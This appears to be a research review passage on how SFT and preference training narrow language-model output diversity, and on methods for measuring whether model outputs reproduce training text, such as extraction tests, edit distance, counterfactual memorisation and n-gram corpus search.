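Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor in a public RLHF pipeline that includes PPO. On a story-writing task, SFT cut it from 4.05 to 2.35, and PPO and DPO each then cut it to 2.17. (*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports the same set of results but gives 2.19 for PPO.) SFT therefore accounted for about nine-tenths of the total fall. A variant of DPO that keeps collecting new preferences on the model's latest answers preserved more of the variety. Of these studies, this one comes closest to a direct comparison of SFT and RLHF, but it covers only one pipeline and one task.

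Whether SFT or DPO narrows outputs more can also differ within a model family. Yang and colleagues found that in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, SFT cut the branching factor by 42.3 per cent and DPO cut it by 20.5 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT cut it by 14.9 per cent and DPO by 25.6 per cent.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures variety differently, based on how surprising each new answer is given the earlier ones. In preregistered tests on two sets of prompts, variety fell at every step from the base model through SFT and DPO to RLVR. The drop at RLVR agrees with the further loss in the Instruct line but conflicts with the small recovery in the Think line.

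In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) measured how a model's outputs changed during reinforcement learning. Tomihari first trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with SFT, then with GRPO, a relative of PPO, using scores from an existing reward model, ArmoRM. During the GRPO stage, first-token entropy fell steadily from epoch to epoch, and embeddings of complete answers moved closer together. Because this narrowing happened after SFT, SFT cannot account for it.

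Tomihari also split the training data by reward. After one epoch, mean first-token entropy was about 1.5 in the high-reward group and 2.4 in the low-reward group, which Tomihari takes as evidence that well-rewarded answers drive the sharpening. However, answers to the prompts in the high-reward group may also have had more predictable openings to begin with. When each model could submit the best of N answers, the advantage of the model trained with reinforcement learning over the SFT model shrank as N grew, so part of its gain was a higher chance of writing good answers that the SFT model could already write.

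### Can a user still get the other answers?

All these measurements describe what a model writes by default. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether a user can still get the alternatives by asking for them. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, with one answer for each side of a cultural contrast, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models to favour one side and then asked them new questions, sometimes with an explicit instruction to answer from the other side.

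The models quickly began to give the trained side by default, whether the method was SFT, DPO or RLHF. They also got worse at taking the other side on request. This loss of *steerability* grew with more training steps and, for DPO and RLHF, with a weaker KL penalty. It extended to topics outside the training questions. The loss came later when models wrote answers in their own words, and some could still argue for a view even when they no longer chose the option that stated it.

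Refusals explained only a small part of the steering failures. In most of them, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Further fine-tuning on this task restored much of the lost steerability and left the model's default behavior mostly unchanged. A model can therefore fail to follow a direct request even when a little more training would restore its ability to do so.

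Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their training signal one-sided and warn that it doesn't represent how companies train commercial models. They also tested opinions rather than memorised documents.

### Similar answers from different models

Narrowing can also make different models resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared training data or training on other models' outputs may be the reason, but say the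 cause is unclear.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarities lack a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which is close to zero, but answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in reply to the same prompt, and 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of their similarity. How much of the rest is specific to machines is unknown, because nobody collected human answers to the same prompts.

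They also re-examined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". New answers from 15 models did concentrate on one image, with 80.5 per cent comparing time to a river, but the rest used many others, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious and says that the unrelated prompts are not a matched baseline.

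The objection is weaker against the Olmo 3 results, because Karouzos and colleagues compare a base model with models trained from it on the same prompts, and a shared prompt makes the answers more similar both before and after that training. However, some of the base model's extra variety comes from answers that are off topic. *Artificial Hivemind* does not compare training stages, so it provides no evidence that RLHF caused the resemblance.

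### Algorithm, training data or raters?

The evidence suggests that SFT data is the main cause of the largest drops in diversity, and that reward optimisation narrows the outputs further. SFT uses no reward or human comparisons, so neither a small β nor raters' preferences can directly explain the narrowing at that stage.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, make the most detailed case that SFT data causes the narrowing. They asked base models and their instruction-tuned versions for stories and had another model label each story's location, genre and other features. Larger base models told more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models mostly told less varied ones. When they trained models themselves, variety fell as the model fitted the SFT data more closely, and adding more SFT examples reduced it further.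 Larger models fit the data better, which would explain why they narrow more.

Springer and colleagues then tested a remedy. They put short notes on topic and content in front of pretraining documents, so that the model learned to write a note before the text. During SFT they excluded the notes from the loss, so that SFT could teach the model how to answer without directly teaching it which subjects to choose. On stories, this closed about 85 per cent of the gap between an SFT model and its base model at 2.5 billion parameters. This result supports their view that ordinary SFT passes on the narrow range of subjects in its data.

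*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow a model. Fine-tuning can bring a model's variety closer to that of its target data, whether the model starts out more or less varied than the data. This fits the Think line, whose SFT examples came from only two models. Both had already been post-trained, so some of the narrowing that looks like an effect of SFT may have begun with their reinforcement learning.

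The base model also contributes to the narrowing. Yang and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, a base model, write answers, and had a much smaller instruction-tuned model supply single words where the base model was unsure. Most of these words came early in the answer, and they were enough to lower the base model's branching factor. The base model evidently already contains narrow continuations, and post-training makes their opening words more likely.

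The algorithm still matters. The formula for π\* shows that the optimum amplifies small differences in reward, and both Tomihari's experiment and the effect of a weaker KL penalty in the work of Dierking and colleagues support this. But RL-Zero kept most of its variety with no KL penalty, so reinforcement learning does not always cause a large loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues note that the Think and Instruct lines ended with almost the same diversity despite their different data. They infer that data determine when and how sharply a model narrows, and that reducing the final amount of narrowing would require changing the algorithm. Two lines are weak evidence for that, especially since one started from a checkpoint of the other.

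The third explanation is that raters like familiar text. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that annotators tend to prefer answers that a base model gives a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct, a tendency called *typicality bias*. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that a reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would also learn the bias, and more data would not remove it.

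The formula for the optimum shows what such a bias would do. Suppose that the reward contains an extra term γ log π_ref(y), where γ is the strength of the bias. The optimum then becomes

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + γ/β) exp(r(y)/β)

If γ equals β, this squares every reference probability before the ordinary reward has any effect. In the earlier example of a passage, a paraphrase and a refusal, if all three had equal ordinary rewards, the passage's probability would rise from 0.60 to 0.78, the same change as lowering the temperature to 0.5. RLHF could therefore make a memorised passage more common even if no annotator recognised it or cared about exact wording. But the finding concerns ordinary answers and may not extend to a page recited in reply to an unrelated question.

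Typicality bias also motivates *Verbalized Sampling*, a prompting method that needs no further training. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or slightly worse. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o to a set of simple questions, for example, the plain request covered 92.8 per cent of the possible answers and the verbalised one 87.2 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. The model can still produce the less common answers, but recovering them through prompting doesn't show whether raters, data or the algorithm had made them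 rare.

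## How can a test tell that an output reproduces training data?

To find copying, researchers have to compare a model's answers with its training text. Measures of variety can't detect copying because they only compare the answers with one another. Researchers also have to decide how to prompt the model, and how long and how exact a match must be. Different choices can give very different rates of copying for the same model.

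### Prompting with a document's opening

The most common test uses a document that the tester knows or suspects was in the training data. The tester takes 100 consecutive tokens from it, gives the model the first 50, and compares the model's continuation with the remaining 50. If they are identical, the passage counts as extracted. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, note that developers routinely publish extraction rates from this kind of test, usually run with greedy decoding, when they release a model.

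The test detects text that a model can continue word for word, but it misses text that the model would reproduce only from a different prompt. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tried openings of 25 to 800 tokens and found that longer ones revealed more memorised passages, though the gains shrank as length increased. They also started a new test every ten characters of a book, because outsiders rarely know how a developer split it into sequences for training. For *The Great Gatsby*, this meant about 27,000 tests.

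The test was run only on models that continue text, because a chat model given half a page of a novel may discuss the page instead of continuing it.

An exact-match test can also give a different result when it is repeated. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) retested sequences that earlier researchers had listed as memorised by the Pythia family of open models, using 32 tokens of prompt and 32 of continuation. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the sequences no longer matched exactly, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers.

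Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, can also miss training data that the model is able to reproduce. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 12B's greedy output matched the document for 36 tokens. The correct next token ranked second, so the model produced a different one and never returned to the passage. If it had produced the correct token, every later token of the passage would have ranked first. When the researchers instead sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2 per cent chance of reproducing the whole passage exactly.

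### Counting how often a passage appears

Hayes and colleagues replace the yes-or-no result with a probability, a method they call *probabilistic extraction*. Let p be the probability that the model writes the exact continuation under a stated decoding rule. The chance that it appears at least once in n samples is again 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so reaching a chance of P takes

n ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − p)

samples. At p = 0.162, ten samples have an 83 per cent chance of including the passage.

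A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate, without drawing any samples, how likely the model is to produce the true continuation of a passage. The tester feeds in the opening and the true continuation, then multiplies the probabilities of the continuation's tokens. Hayes and colleagues checked this method against 1,000 samples for each of 250 passages, and the results agreed.

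With greedy decoding, Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3 per cent of 10,000 examples from a collection of Enron emails. With enough sampling, it reproduced as much as 9.04 per cent. Greedy decoding can also rank two models wrongly. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same corpus, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of samples. Comparing a model before and after RLHF with greedy decoding alone could lead to the same error.

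The earlier example of a passage, a paraphrase and a refusal shows how. At β = 0.5, training lowered the passage's probability from 0.60 to 0.07 and raised the refusal's to 0.66. If the three answers start with different tokens, the tests give these results:

| Test | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Passage | Refusal |
| Chance of the passage in 1 sample | 60% | 7% |
| Chance in 10 samples | 99.99% | 52% |
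| Chance in 100 samples | Almost 100% | 99.9% |
| Samples needed for a 90% chance | 3 | 32 |

A tester who used only greedy decoding would report that the model no longer produces the passage, but at least one of ten samples would still contain it about half the time. Anyone testing a preference-trained model should therefore sample repeatedly, or calculate the passage's probability directly if the weights are public.

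The number of samples also limits what a tester can conclude when a passage doesn't appear. After ten samples without it, the tester can rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, only a chance above about 26 per cent that the model produces the passage in any one sample. That limit falls to about 3 per cent after a hundred samples and 0.3 per cent after a thousand.

Greedy decoding can also exaggerate copying, as with the earlier passage in which every token has a probability of 0.51. Hayes and colleagues found that rates measured with greedy decoding may overstate how much copying users will see if they make only a few attempts.

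### The fifty-token minimum

Short matches can be coincidences, so tests usually require a minimum length, which Cooper gives as 50 tokens, or about 37 English words. Longer matches are less likely to be coincidences because each extra word multiplies the number of ways the text could have gone. Suppose a model has never seen a passage but gives each token in it a probability of 0.3, because ordinary English is fairly predictable. It would produce a given five-token stretch of the passage about once in 400 attempts, and a given 50-token stretch less than once in 10²⁶.

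Comparing a long answer with a whole book creates millions of chances for a five-word phrase in one to match a phrase in the other. This is one reason Cooper rejects a study of books that counted such matches as memorisation.

Researchers check how often a test wrongly finds copying by running it on text the model cannot have seen, called a *negative control*. Cooper and colleagues used a novel published in 2025, after the cutoff for Llama 3.1's training data. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, none of its roughly 62,000 test passages had a probability as high as 10⁻¹⁵. They count a passage as extracted only if its probability is at least 0.001, which requires an average probability of about 87 per cent per token. This threshold is far above any probability they found for unseen text, so it probably misses some memorised passages.

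Even a long match isn't evidence of memorisation if the prompt gave the text away. In Cooper's simplest example, a user gives a chatbot the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, tells it to repeat the sentence, and treats the reply as evidence of memorisation. Other leaks are harder to spot. In an invented example, a prompt describes a hobbit named Frodo who decides with his companion Sam to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of the imaginary book. The prompt supplied the names and the place, but a filter for five-word overlaps would miss the leak because the prompt and the answer share no run of five words. Cooper accepts that this kind of leakage couldn't explain an exact match of 200 words.

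### Allowing for small changes

An exact-match test misses a copy with one altered comma. The usual remedy is *edit distance*, the number of characters or tokens you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Dividing this number by the length of the longer text gives a score from 0, for identical texts, to 1. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) counts a score of 0.1 or less as a match, so two 200-character passages can differ by up to 20 character edits and still match.

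This score can miss an exact copy if the model keeps writing after it. In an example from Pappu and colleagues, the model reproduced the target line of code exactly, but the several lines it wrote next raised the distance to 0.82. They therefore slide a window of the target's length along the answer and keep the smallest distance, here 0. They observe that RLHF usually makes completions longer, so without the window, RLHF could seem to reduce copying just by adding text.

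Edit distance misses a copy whose sentences have been reordered. It is also hard to combine with probabilistic extraction, because the tester has to add up the probabilities of all acceptable variants. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, replacing just one token in a fifty-token passage allows about 2.5 million variants. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reduces the computation needed for the estimate by using beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once.

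### Comparing with a control model

Sometimes a model's output matches a document because the prompt has only one sensible continuation. Pappu and colleagues give the example of code that ends in "range(10". Any competent model will close the bracket, whether or not it trained on the file the code came from.

*Counterfactual memorisation* tests for this by asking what the model would have written without the document. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines it for an example x as

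mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

Here S is a random part of the dataset, A(S) is the model trained on it, and M measures how well that model does on x. M could be 1 if the model reproduces x and 0 if it doesn't. If eight of ten models trained with x reproduce it, and one of ten trained without x does, the estimate is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

Training that many language models takes a lot of compute. *TRAP* (2026) points out that the estimate from a single pair of models, each trained on a different half of the data, is right on average but noisy in any particular case. Pappu and colleagues use one fixed control model for all their examples. They count an example as memorised if the model that trained on it comes within 0.1 of the target and the control doesn't. They exclude targets that are shorter than ten tokens or closely resemble something in the prompt. These precautions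 let them test lines of code much shorter than fifty tokens.

Their control model had learned to complete code but had not seen any of the test examples. If those examples share a style that the control never learned, some matches could come from that style rather than memory of a particular example. The method in *TRAP* reduces this problem by training both models on the same kind of data.

Duplicates cause the opposite error. If a poem appears on a hundred websites and the researcher removes one copy, the models trained with and without that copy will both recite the poem, and its counterfactual score will be near zero. The score correctly measures how little difference that one web page made, but it fails as a test of whether the model has memorised the poem.

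Comparing a base model with its RLHF version measures only how post-training changed the outputs. It is not a counterfactual test of pretraining data, because both models were pretrained on the same documents.

### Searching the corpus

The tests above start with a known document. To check ordinary answers, researchers instead start with the output and search the training corpus for its runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The output's *n-gram overlap* is the share of these runs that appear in the corpus. The Creativity Index uses a similar search to measure how much of a text someone could piece together from existing web pages.

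*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all the training data of the open OLMo models, which for one of them is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur verbatim in the data. It keeps about one stretch for every twenty tokens of the answer, choosing those made up of the least common tokens, and shows up to ten source documents for each. A sorted index lets it do this in about 4.5 seconds.

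Such a search can find sources that nobody thought to test, but it also finds harmless matches. In one example, OLMo correctly calculated the number of ways to choose four things from ten, and the same line of arithmetic appeared in its post-training data. Many models would write that line without having memorised it.

A test that looks for shared runs of n words flags common phrases if n is small and misses lightly edited copies if n is large. If a writer changes every tenth word of an article, the result shares 90 per cent of its words with the original but no run of ten words.

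Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, show how much an exact search can miss. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and collected about 152,000 sequences of 50 tokens whose second half it completed exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed up to 40 per cent of the deleted sequences. When the researchers also deleted stretches that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with a sequence, new models still completed about 1 per cent.

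A search for the sources of some randomly chosen survivors found near-duplicates in the original data every time. Under the strictest filter, more of the survivors were patterns that a model can infer, such as counting in Roman numerals. The models had to complete only 25 tokens, half the usual minimum, which makes success easier.

In a second experiment, they fine-tuned models on damaged copies of a text too recent to be in the models' earlier training data. Even when half the tokens were replaced with random ones, a model with only half a billion parameters learned to produce the undamaged text. A model can therefore learn a passage from a corpus even if an n-gram search of that corpus would not find it.

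### Matching by meaning

Embeddings can find copies that string matching misses. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo 2 13B with a marker that opens a user's turn, then compared the outputs with the model's post-training data. In one case, the model wrote a multiple-choice problem on the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. The training data contain the same problem, with the same correct answer (5184) in the same position and nearly the same working. Only the wrong options and a few connecting phrases differ.

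The two texts have an edit-distance similarity of 0.699, well below the usual threshold of 0.9, but an embedding similarity of 0.986. A reader comparing them would probably conclude that the model had learned this problem in training, so string matching gives the wrong answer here.

But counting every such match as reproduction means that the wording no longer has to be the same. Barbero and colleagues set their threshold at 0.95 after inspecting examples by hand. One match at 0.95 pairs a generated problem about Emily, who was 54 inches tall and has a brother, with a training example in which she was 55 inches tall and has a sister. The answers also differ (60 and 61 inches). The model has reused a template, which is what Barbero and colleagues want to detect, because templates are valuable as training data. The same tolerance would be a fault in a privacy test, because a message with one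 wrong digit in a phone number could score close to 1 without revealing the real number.

The scores also need a baseline. When the researchers prompted the model with only a start-of-text marker, its outputs still had an average similarity of 0.857 to their closest training examples. With about 939,000 training examples, even a newly written school problem will often be close to one of them.

### Which document did the text come from?

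A long, exact match can show that a model memorised a passage, but not where it learned it. Phi 4's training data did not include whole copyrighted books, but when Cooper and colleagues tested the model on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, four small parts of the book passed the extraction test. These were famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, and Phi 4 very likely memorised them from other sources. Llama 3.1 was trained on the book and reproduces the same quotations, but it too may have learned them elsewhere.

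Someone who argues that a developer trained on a particular file needs to know the source of the passage a model outputs, but someone who argues only that the model contains a copy of the passage may not. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the output.

The source is even harder to identify when the text has been edited. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The new names broke long matches into short pieces that many files share, and the true source no longer came first in the results.

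The best evidence that an output came from a particular source is that it contains text found nowhere else. Researchers can create such text by inserting a unique made-up sequence, called a canary, into the data before training. They can also remove a document and all its near-duplicates, then retrain the model to see whether it still produces the text, but this is rarely affordable for a large model.

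It can also be unclear which stage of training a memorised example came from. Barbero and colleagues found that models were much more likely to memorise post-training examples if similar ones appeared in earlier training data. If a model recites a problem from its SFT dataset, it may have learned that problem during pretraining.

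## Do preference-trained models copy pretraining text less in ordinary use?

Post-trained models seem to recite long stretches of pretraining text less often than their base models do. The evidence on short phrases conflicts. One widely cited study found that overlap with web text rose after RLHF, while two later ones found that it fell after post-training. How much a model copies also depends heavily on the kind of writing a user asks for.

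### From Llama 3.1 to Tülu 3

In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) measured copying at three points in one public pipeline, as a baseline for a training method meant to reduce it. They tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the same model after Tülu 3's SFT stage, and the finished Tülu 3 8B, which had also gone through DPO and reinforcement learning.

For web snippets, the model received 64 tokens of a document and had to write the next 32. For books, it received 200 tokens and had to write 50. A continuation counted as reproduced if the longest sequence of words it shared with the original, in the same order but with gaps allowed, was more than half as long as the original. This criterion is looser than the exact match that most extraction tests require.

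The creative-writing test is closer to ordinary use. The model wrote stories, poems and speeches, and the researchers measured their 11-gram overlap with the Pile, a public corpus used in place of Llama's undisclosed training data. They also asked the model for the openings of named public-domain books and for named poems, to see whether it could still quote on request.

| Test (per cent) | Base model | After SFT | After DPO and reinforcement learning |
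|---|---|---|---|
| Web snippets reproduced | 33.4 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| Book snippets reproduced | 16.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 11-gram overlap in creative writing | 17.3 | 15.0 | 8.7 |
| Quotations recalled on request | 26.5 | 30.0 | 28.0 |

SFT accounts for 84 per cent of the total fall on web snippets and 96 per cent on books. In creative writing, most of the fall came after SFT. The averages in the table put SFT's share there at 27 per cent, but the table gives the average after SFT as 15.0, while the scores for the three genres average 16.7. Using 16.7 would cut SFT's share to 7 per cent. Chen and colleagues report no checkpoint between DPO and reinforcement learning, so their figures can't separate the effects of those two stages.

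The book result may arise partly because chat models tend to discuss a page of a novel instead of continuing it. When the researchers asked directly for a text, the SFT model recited slightly more than the base model did, though the base model's score may be low because it had not been trained to follow requests. The contrast between the two kinds of prompt fits the earlier example of the sonnet and the copied sleep manual.

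### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion using the Creativity Index, their measure of overlap with web text. For each length L from 5 to 12, they calculate U(L), the share of the text's words that do not belong to any run of L or more words that also occurs in a reference corpus. The index is the sum

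U(5) + U(6) + … + U(12)

so a text with no matches scores 8 and a text copied whole scores 0. The reference corpus was RedPajama, a very large collection of web pages.

Lu and colleagues gave models the first sentence of a published novel and asked for a few more paragraphs, up to 288 tokens. They compared base models from the GPT-3, LLaMA 2 and OLMo families with their preference-trained counterparts, using an index that falls as more of a text's wording is found on the web. In a sample of 600, the index was on average 30.1 per cent lower after RLHF, so the preference-trained models used more existing wording.

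Lu and colleagues also counted near-verbatim matches, which are phrases whose words are close in meaning to those of a phrase in the corpus. With these included, the index fell by only 8.9 per cent, so RLHF seems to have changed the models' wording more than their content. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a style that people prefer.

The term "RLHF" is used loosely here, because the OLMo model went through SFT and DPO. Lu and colleagues didn't test any model after SFT alone, so the whole fall could have happened before preference training began.

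### Can both results be right?

A model can stop copying passages and still use more stock phrases. Suppose a base model writes a 100-word text that contains one copied passage of 20 words and no other match. Its Creativity Index is 8 × 0.8, or 6.4. After training, the model writes a 100-word text with ten separate seven-word clichés and no copied passage. The index falls to 5.9, which looks like more copying. But the share of 11-word runs with a match falls from 11 per cent to zero.

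Run length could therefore explain the disagreement. But Chen and colleagues also calculated a version of the Creativity Index, which averages over run lengths from 5 to 11, on writing tasks from Lu and colleagues.

| Genre and measure | Base model | After SFT | Finished Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, 11-gram overlap (%) | 17.3 | 19.8 | 7.5 |
| Poems, 11-gram overlap (%) | 12.4 | 7.1 | 1.8 |
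| Speeches, 11-gram overlap (%) | 22.3 | 23.3 | 16.8 |
| Stories, Creativity Index | 0.378 | 0.352 | 0.488 |
| Poems, Creativity Index | 0.472 | 0.548 | 0.654 |
| Speeches, Creativity Index | 0.393 | 0.349 | 0.398 |

Averaged over the three genres, the index rose by 24 per cent between the base model and the finished Tülu 3, while 5-gram overlap fell only from 97.8 to 96.1 per cent. The two studies' results therefore conflict even when they use nearly the same measure, so run length can't fully explain the difference.

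Lu and colleagues tested older models, but age doesn't explain everything either. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, compared OLMo-7B with its instruction-tuned version, from one of the families in the earlier study. They searched for each output's n-grams in the data the models had actually trained on. The share of 5-grams *not* in that data rose after post-training from 37 to 42 per cent for story endings, from 41 to 71 per cent for lines of poetry, and from 52 to 56 per cent for solutions to practical problems. (These shares aren't comparable with the 5-gram overlaps above 90 per cent in Chen and colleagues' results, which may count words instead of runs. A word in the middle of a text belongs to five different 5-grams, so it is very likely to be in at least one that matches.)

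The 30.1 per cent fall is an average over several models, so OLMo's own fall could have been smaller. Still, Padmakumar and colleagues treat the results as conflicting and suggest that the choice of reference corpus explains the conflict. A search of the wider web finds phrases that the model never saw in training, and a model that moves towards common phrasing will match more of them. This is plausible, but the index also rose for Llama 3.1 when measured against the Pile, which isn't that model's own training corpus either. Nobody in these studies checked the same outputs against both kinds of corpus.

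Prompting may also have contributed. Padmakumar and colleagues showed their base models five worked examples before each task. Lu and colleagues list only plain instructions, such as a request to write a few paragraphs for a novel, and a base model may respond to those with odd output that matches no existing text. That would inflate its Creativity Index. But the same effect should have raised the index of the base model in Chen and colleagues' test, and that model scored lower than the finished Tülu 3.

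The post-training recipe is the best-supported explanation. After SFT alone, the index was 7 per cent lower than the base model's for stories and 11 per cent lower for speeches, which is the direction Lu and colleagues found. DPO and reinforcement learning then raised both scores above the base model's, though only slightly for speeches. A different recipe could plausibly have left both scores below the base model's. Confirming this would require applying two recipes to one base model and searching the same corpus for matches.

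### Stock phrases and copied passages

None of these measures accounts for how far a match extends beyond about a dozen words. Four 12-word clichés lower the Creativity Index as much as one copied 48-word passage, although only the passage would probably worry a copyright owner.

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, looked at longer matches in replies to everyday requests. They gave 3,696 prompts to eleven chat models released in 2024 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The prompts asked for texts such as tutorials, film reviews and letters of recommendation. They excluded text that the prompt had supplied, then searched 10 terabytes of web text for every string of at least 50 characters in the replies. Fifty characters is about a quarter to a third of the usual 50-token minimum.

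On average, 7 to 15 per cent of a model's text lay inside such strings. Gemini models had the lowest rates and Claude 3 Opus the highest. The researchers found similar rates in about 73,000 real conversations with older chatbots.

Many of the matches were stock phrases. Llama 3.1 8B wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anyone might write, but GPT-4o wrote "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", a fragment that appears on only a handful of web pages. Both kinds of match count equally towards the average, so a rate of 15 per cent does not mean that a model copied 15 per cent of its text from particular documents.

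Two further results help to distinguish memorised text from stock phrases. Models asked for news stories about events before their training cutoff had almost twice the overlap of models asked about later events. Both sets of stories use the stock language of journalism, so most of the difference probably comes from memorised coverage. The lengths of the matches also suggest memorisation. About 2.5 per cent of replies contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01 per cent contained one of at least 1,000, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. At that rate, about a hundred in a million replies would contain a match that long.

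Among the longest matches, Claude 3 Opus produced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku produced 1,024 characters of code for setting up a web server. Six of the nine longest matches that the researchers examined contained code, although no prompt explicitly asked for a program.

Explanatory text overlapped with the web at least three times as much as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles overlapped by more than 27 per cent on average. Half of the short stories written for prompts from a Reddit writing forum had no 50-character match with the web. The creative-writing tests that Chen, Lu and their colleagues rely on therefore cover the kind of request least likely to produce copied text.

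### How much people copy

Some overlap is unavoidable, so Aerni and colleagues compared the models with people doing the same tasks. They collected short stories, film reviews and explanations that people posted online after the models' training cutoffs. In all three groups, the median human text had no match of 50 characters. For the models, the median share of text in such matches was as high as 7.5 per cent, though GPT models also had a median of zero on creative writing.

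Human film reviews had a median overlap of zero, but a few reviewers who copied almost everything raised the average to more than 7 per cent. The researchers checked 135 reviews with at least 80 per cent overlap and found that 101 were copies of older reviews on the same site and 21 came from other websites. The models instead mixed a moderate amount of existing text into many of their answers.

Aerni and colleagues tested only chat models, so this comparison doesn't show whether preference training raised or lowered the overlap.

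### Asking for original text

Users can also ask a model not to copy. Aerni and colleagues added an instruction to avoid any text that already exists on the internet. Average overlap fell from about 16 to about 6 per cent for Llama 3.1 models, and by at least three percentage points for GPT and Claude models. Some replies still contained matches of 600 to 700 characters.

Chen and colleagues gave Tülu 3 the same instruction and saw much less change. Creative-writing overlap fell from 8.7 to 8.4 per cent, and reproduction of web snippets fell from 19.9 to 16.0 per cent. The instruction also reduced recall of requested quotations from 28.0 to 17.3 per cent, so it suppressed some copying that the user wanted. Lu and colleagues tried ten prompts that urged ChatGPT to be bold or creative, and found no significant change in its Creativity Index.

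The tasks may account for part of this difference. Aerni and colleagues tested the instruction on tutorials and encyclopedia articles as well as creative pieces, but left out the Reddit story prompts. Their models started with more overlap, so it could fall further. The instructions also differed, since one asked for creativity and the other asked for wording that nobody could find online.

### Base models without an extraction attempt

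Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured how readily base models reproduce training text when nobody is trying to extract it. They chose three models whose whole training corpus is public, so that they could search it. Comma is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on openly licensed English text, DFM Decoder is Comma after further pretraining on a mixture of Danish and English, and Olmo 3 is represented by its 32-billion-parameter base version.

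Each model wrote 10,000 continuations of at most 256 tokens in each of five settings: no prompt, one common word such as "The", an everyday sentence, a sentence on a subject close to its training data, or the first 50 tokens of a training document. The researchers discarded sentences of either kind that appeared whole in the training data, including 826 of the 2,000 everyday sentences for Olmo 3.

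The table gives the percentage of continuations that shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the training corpus, excluding loops of one repeated phrase.

| Model and corpus searched | No prompt | One word | Everyday sentence | Related sentence | Document opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, English | 17.7 | 10.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 13.6 |
| DFM Decoder, English | 1.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 11.4 |
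| DFM Decoder, Danish | 11.0 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 10.1 |
| Olmo 3 32B, its own corpus | 41.4 | 8.6 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 9.0 |

Less than 1 per cent of each model's continuations of everyday sentences contained a long match. When each model had ten attempts per sentence, between 3.3 and 7.2 per cent of the sentences led to at least one long match.

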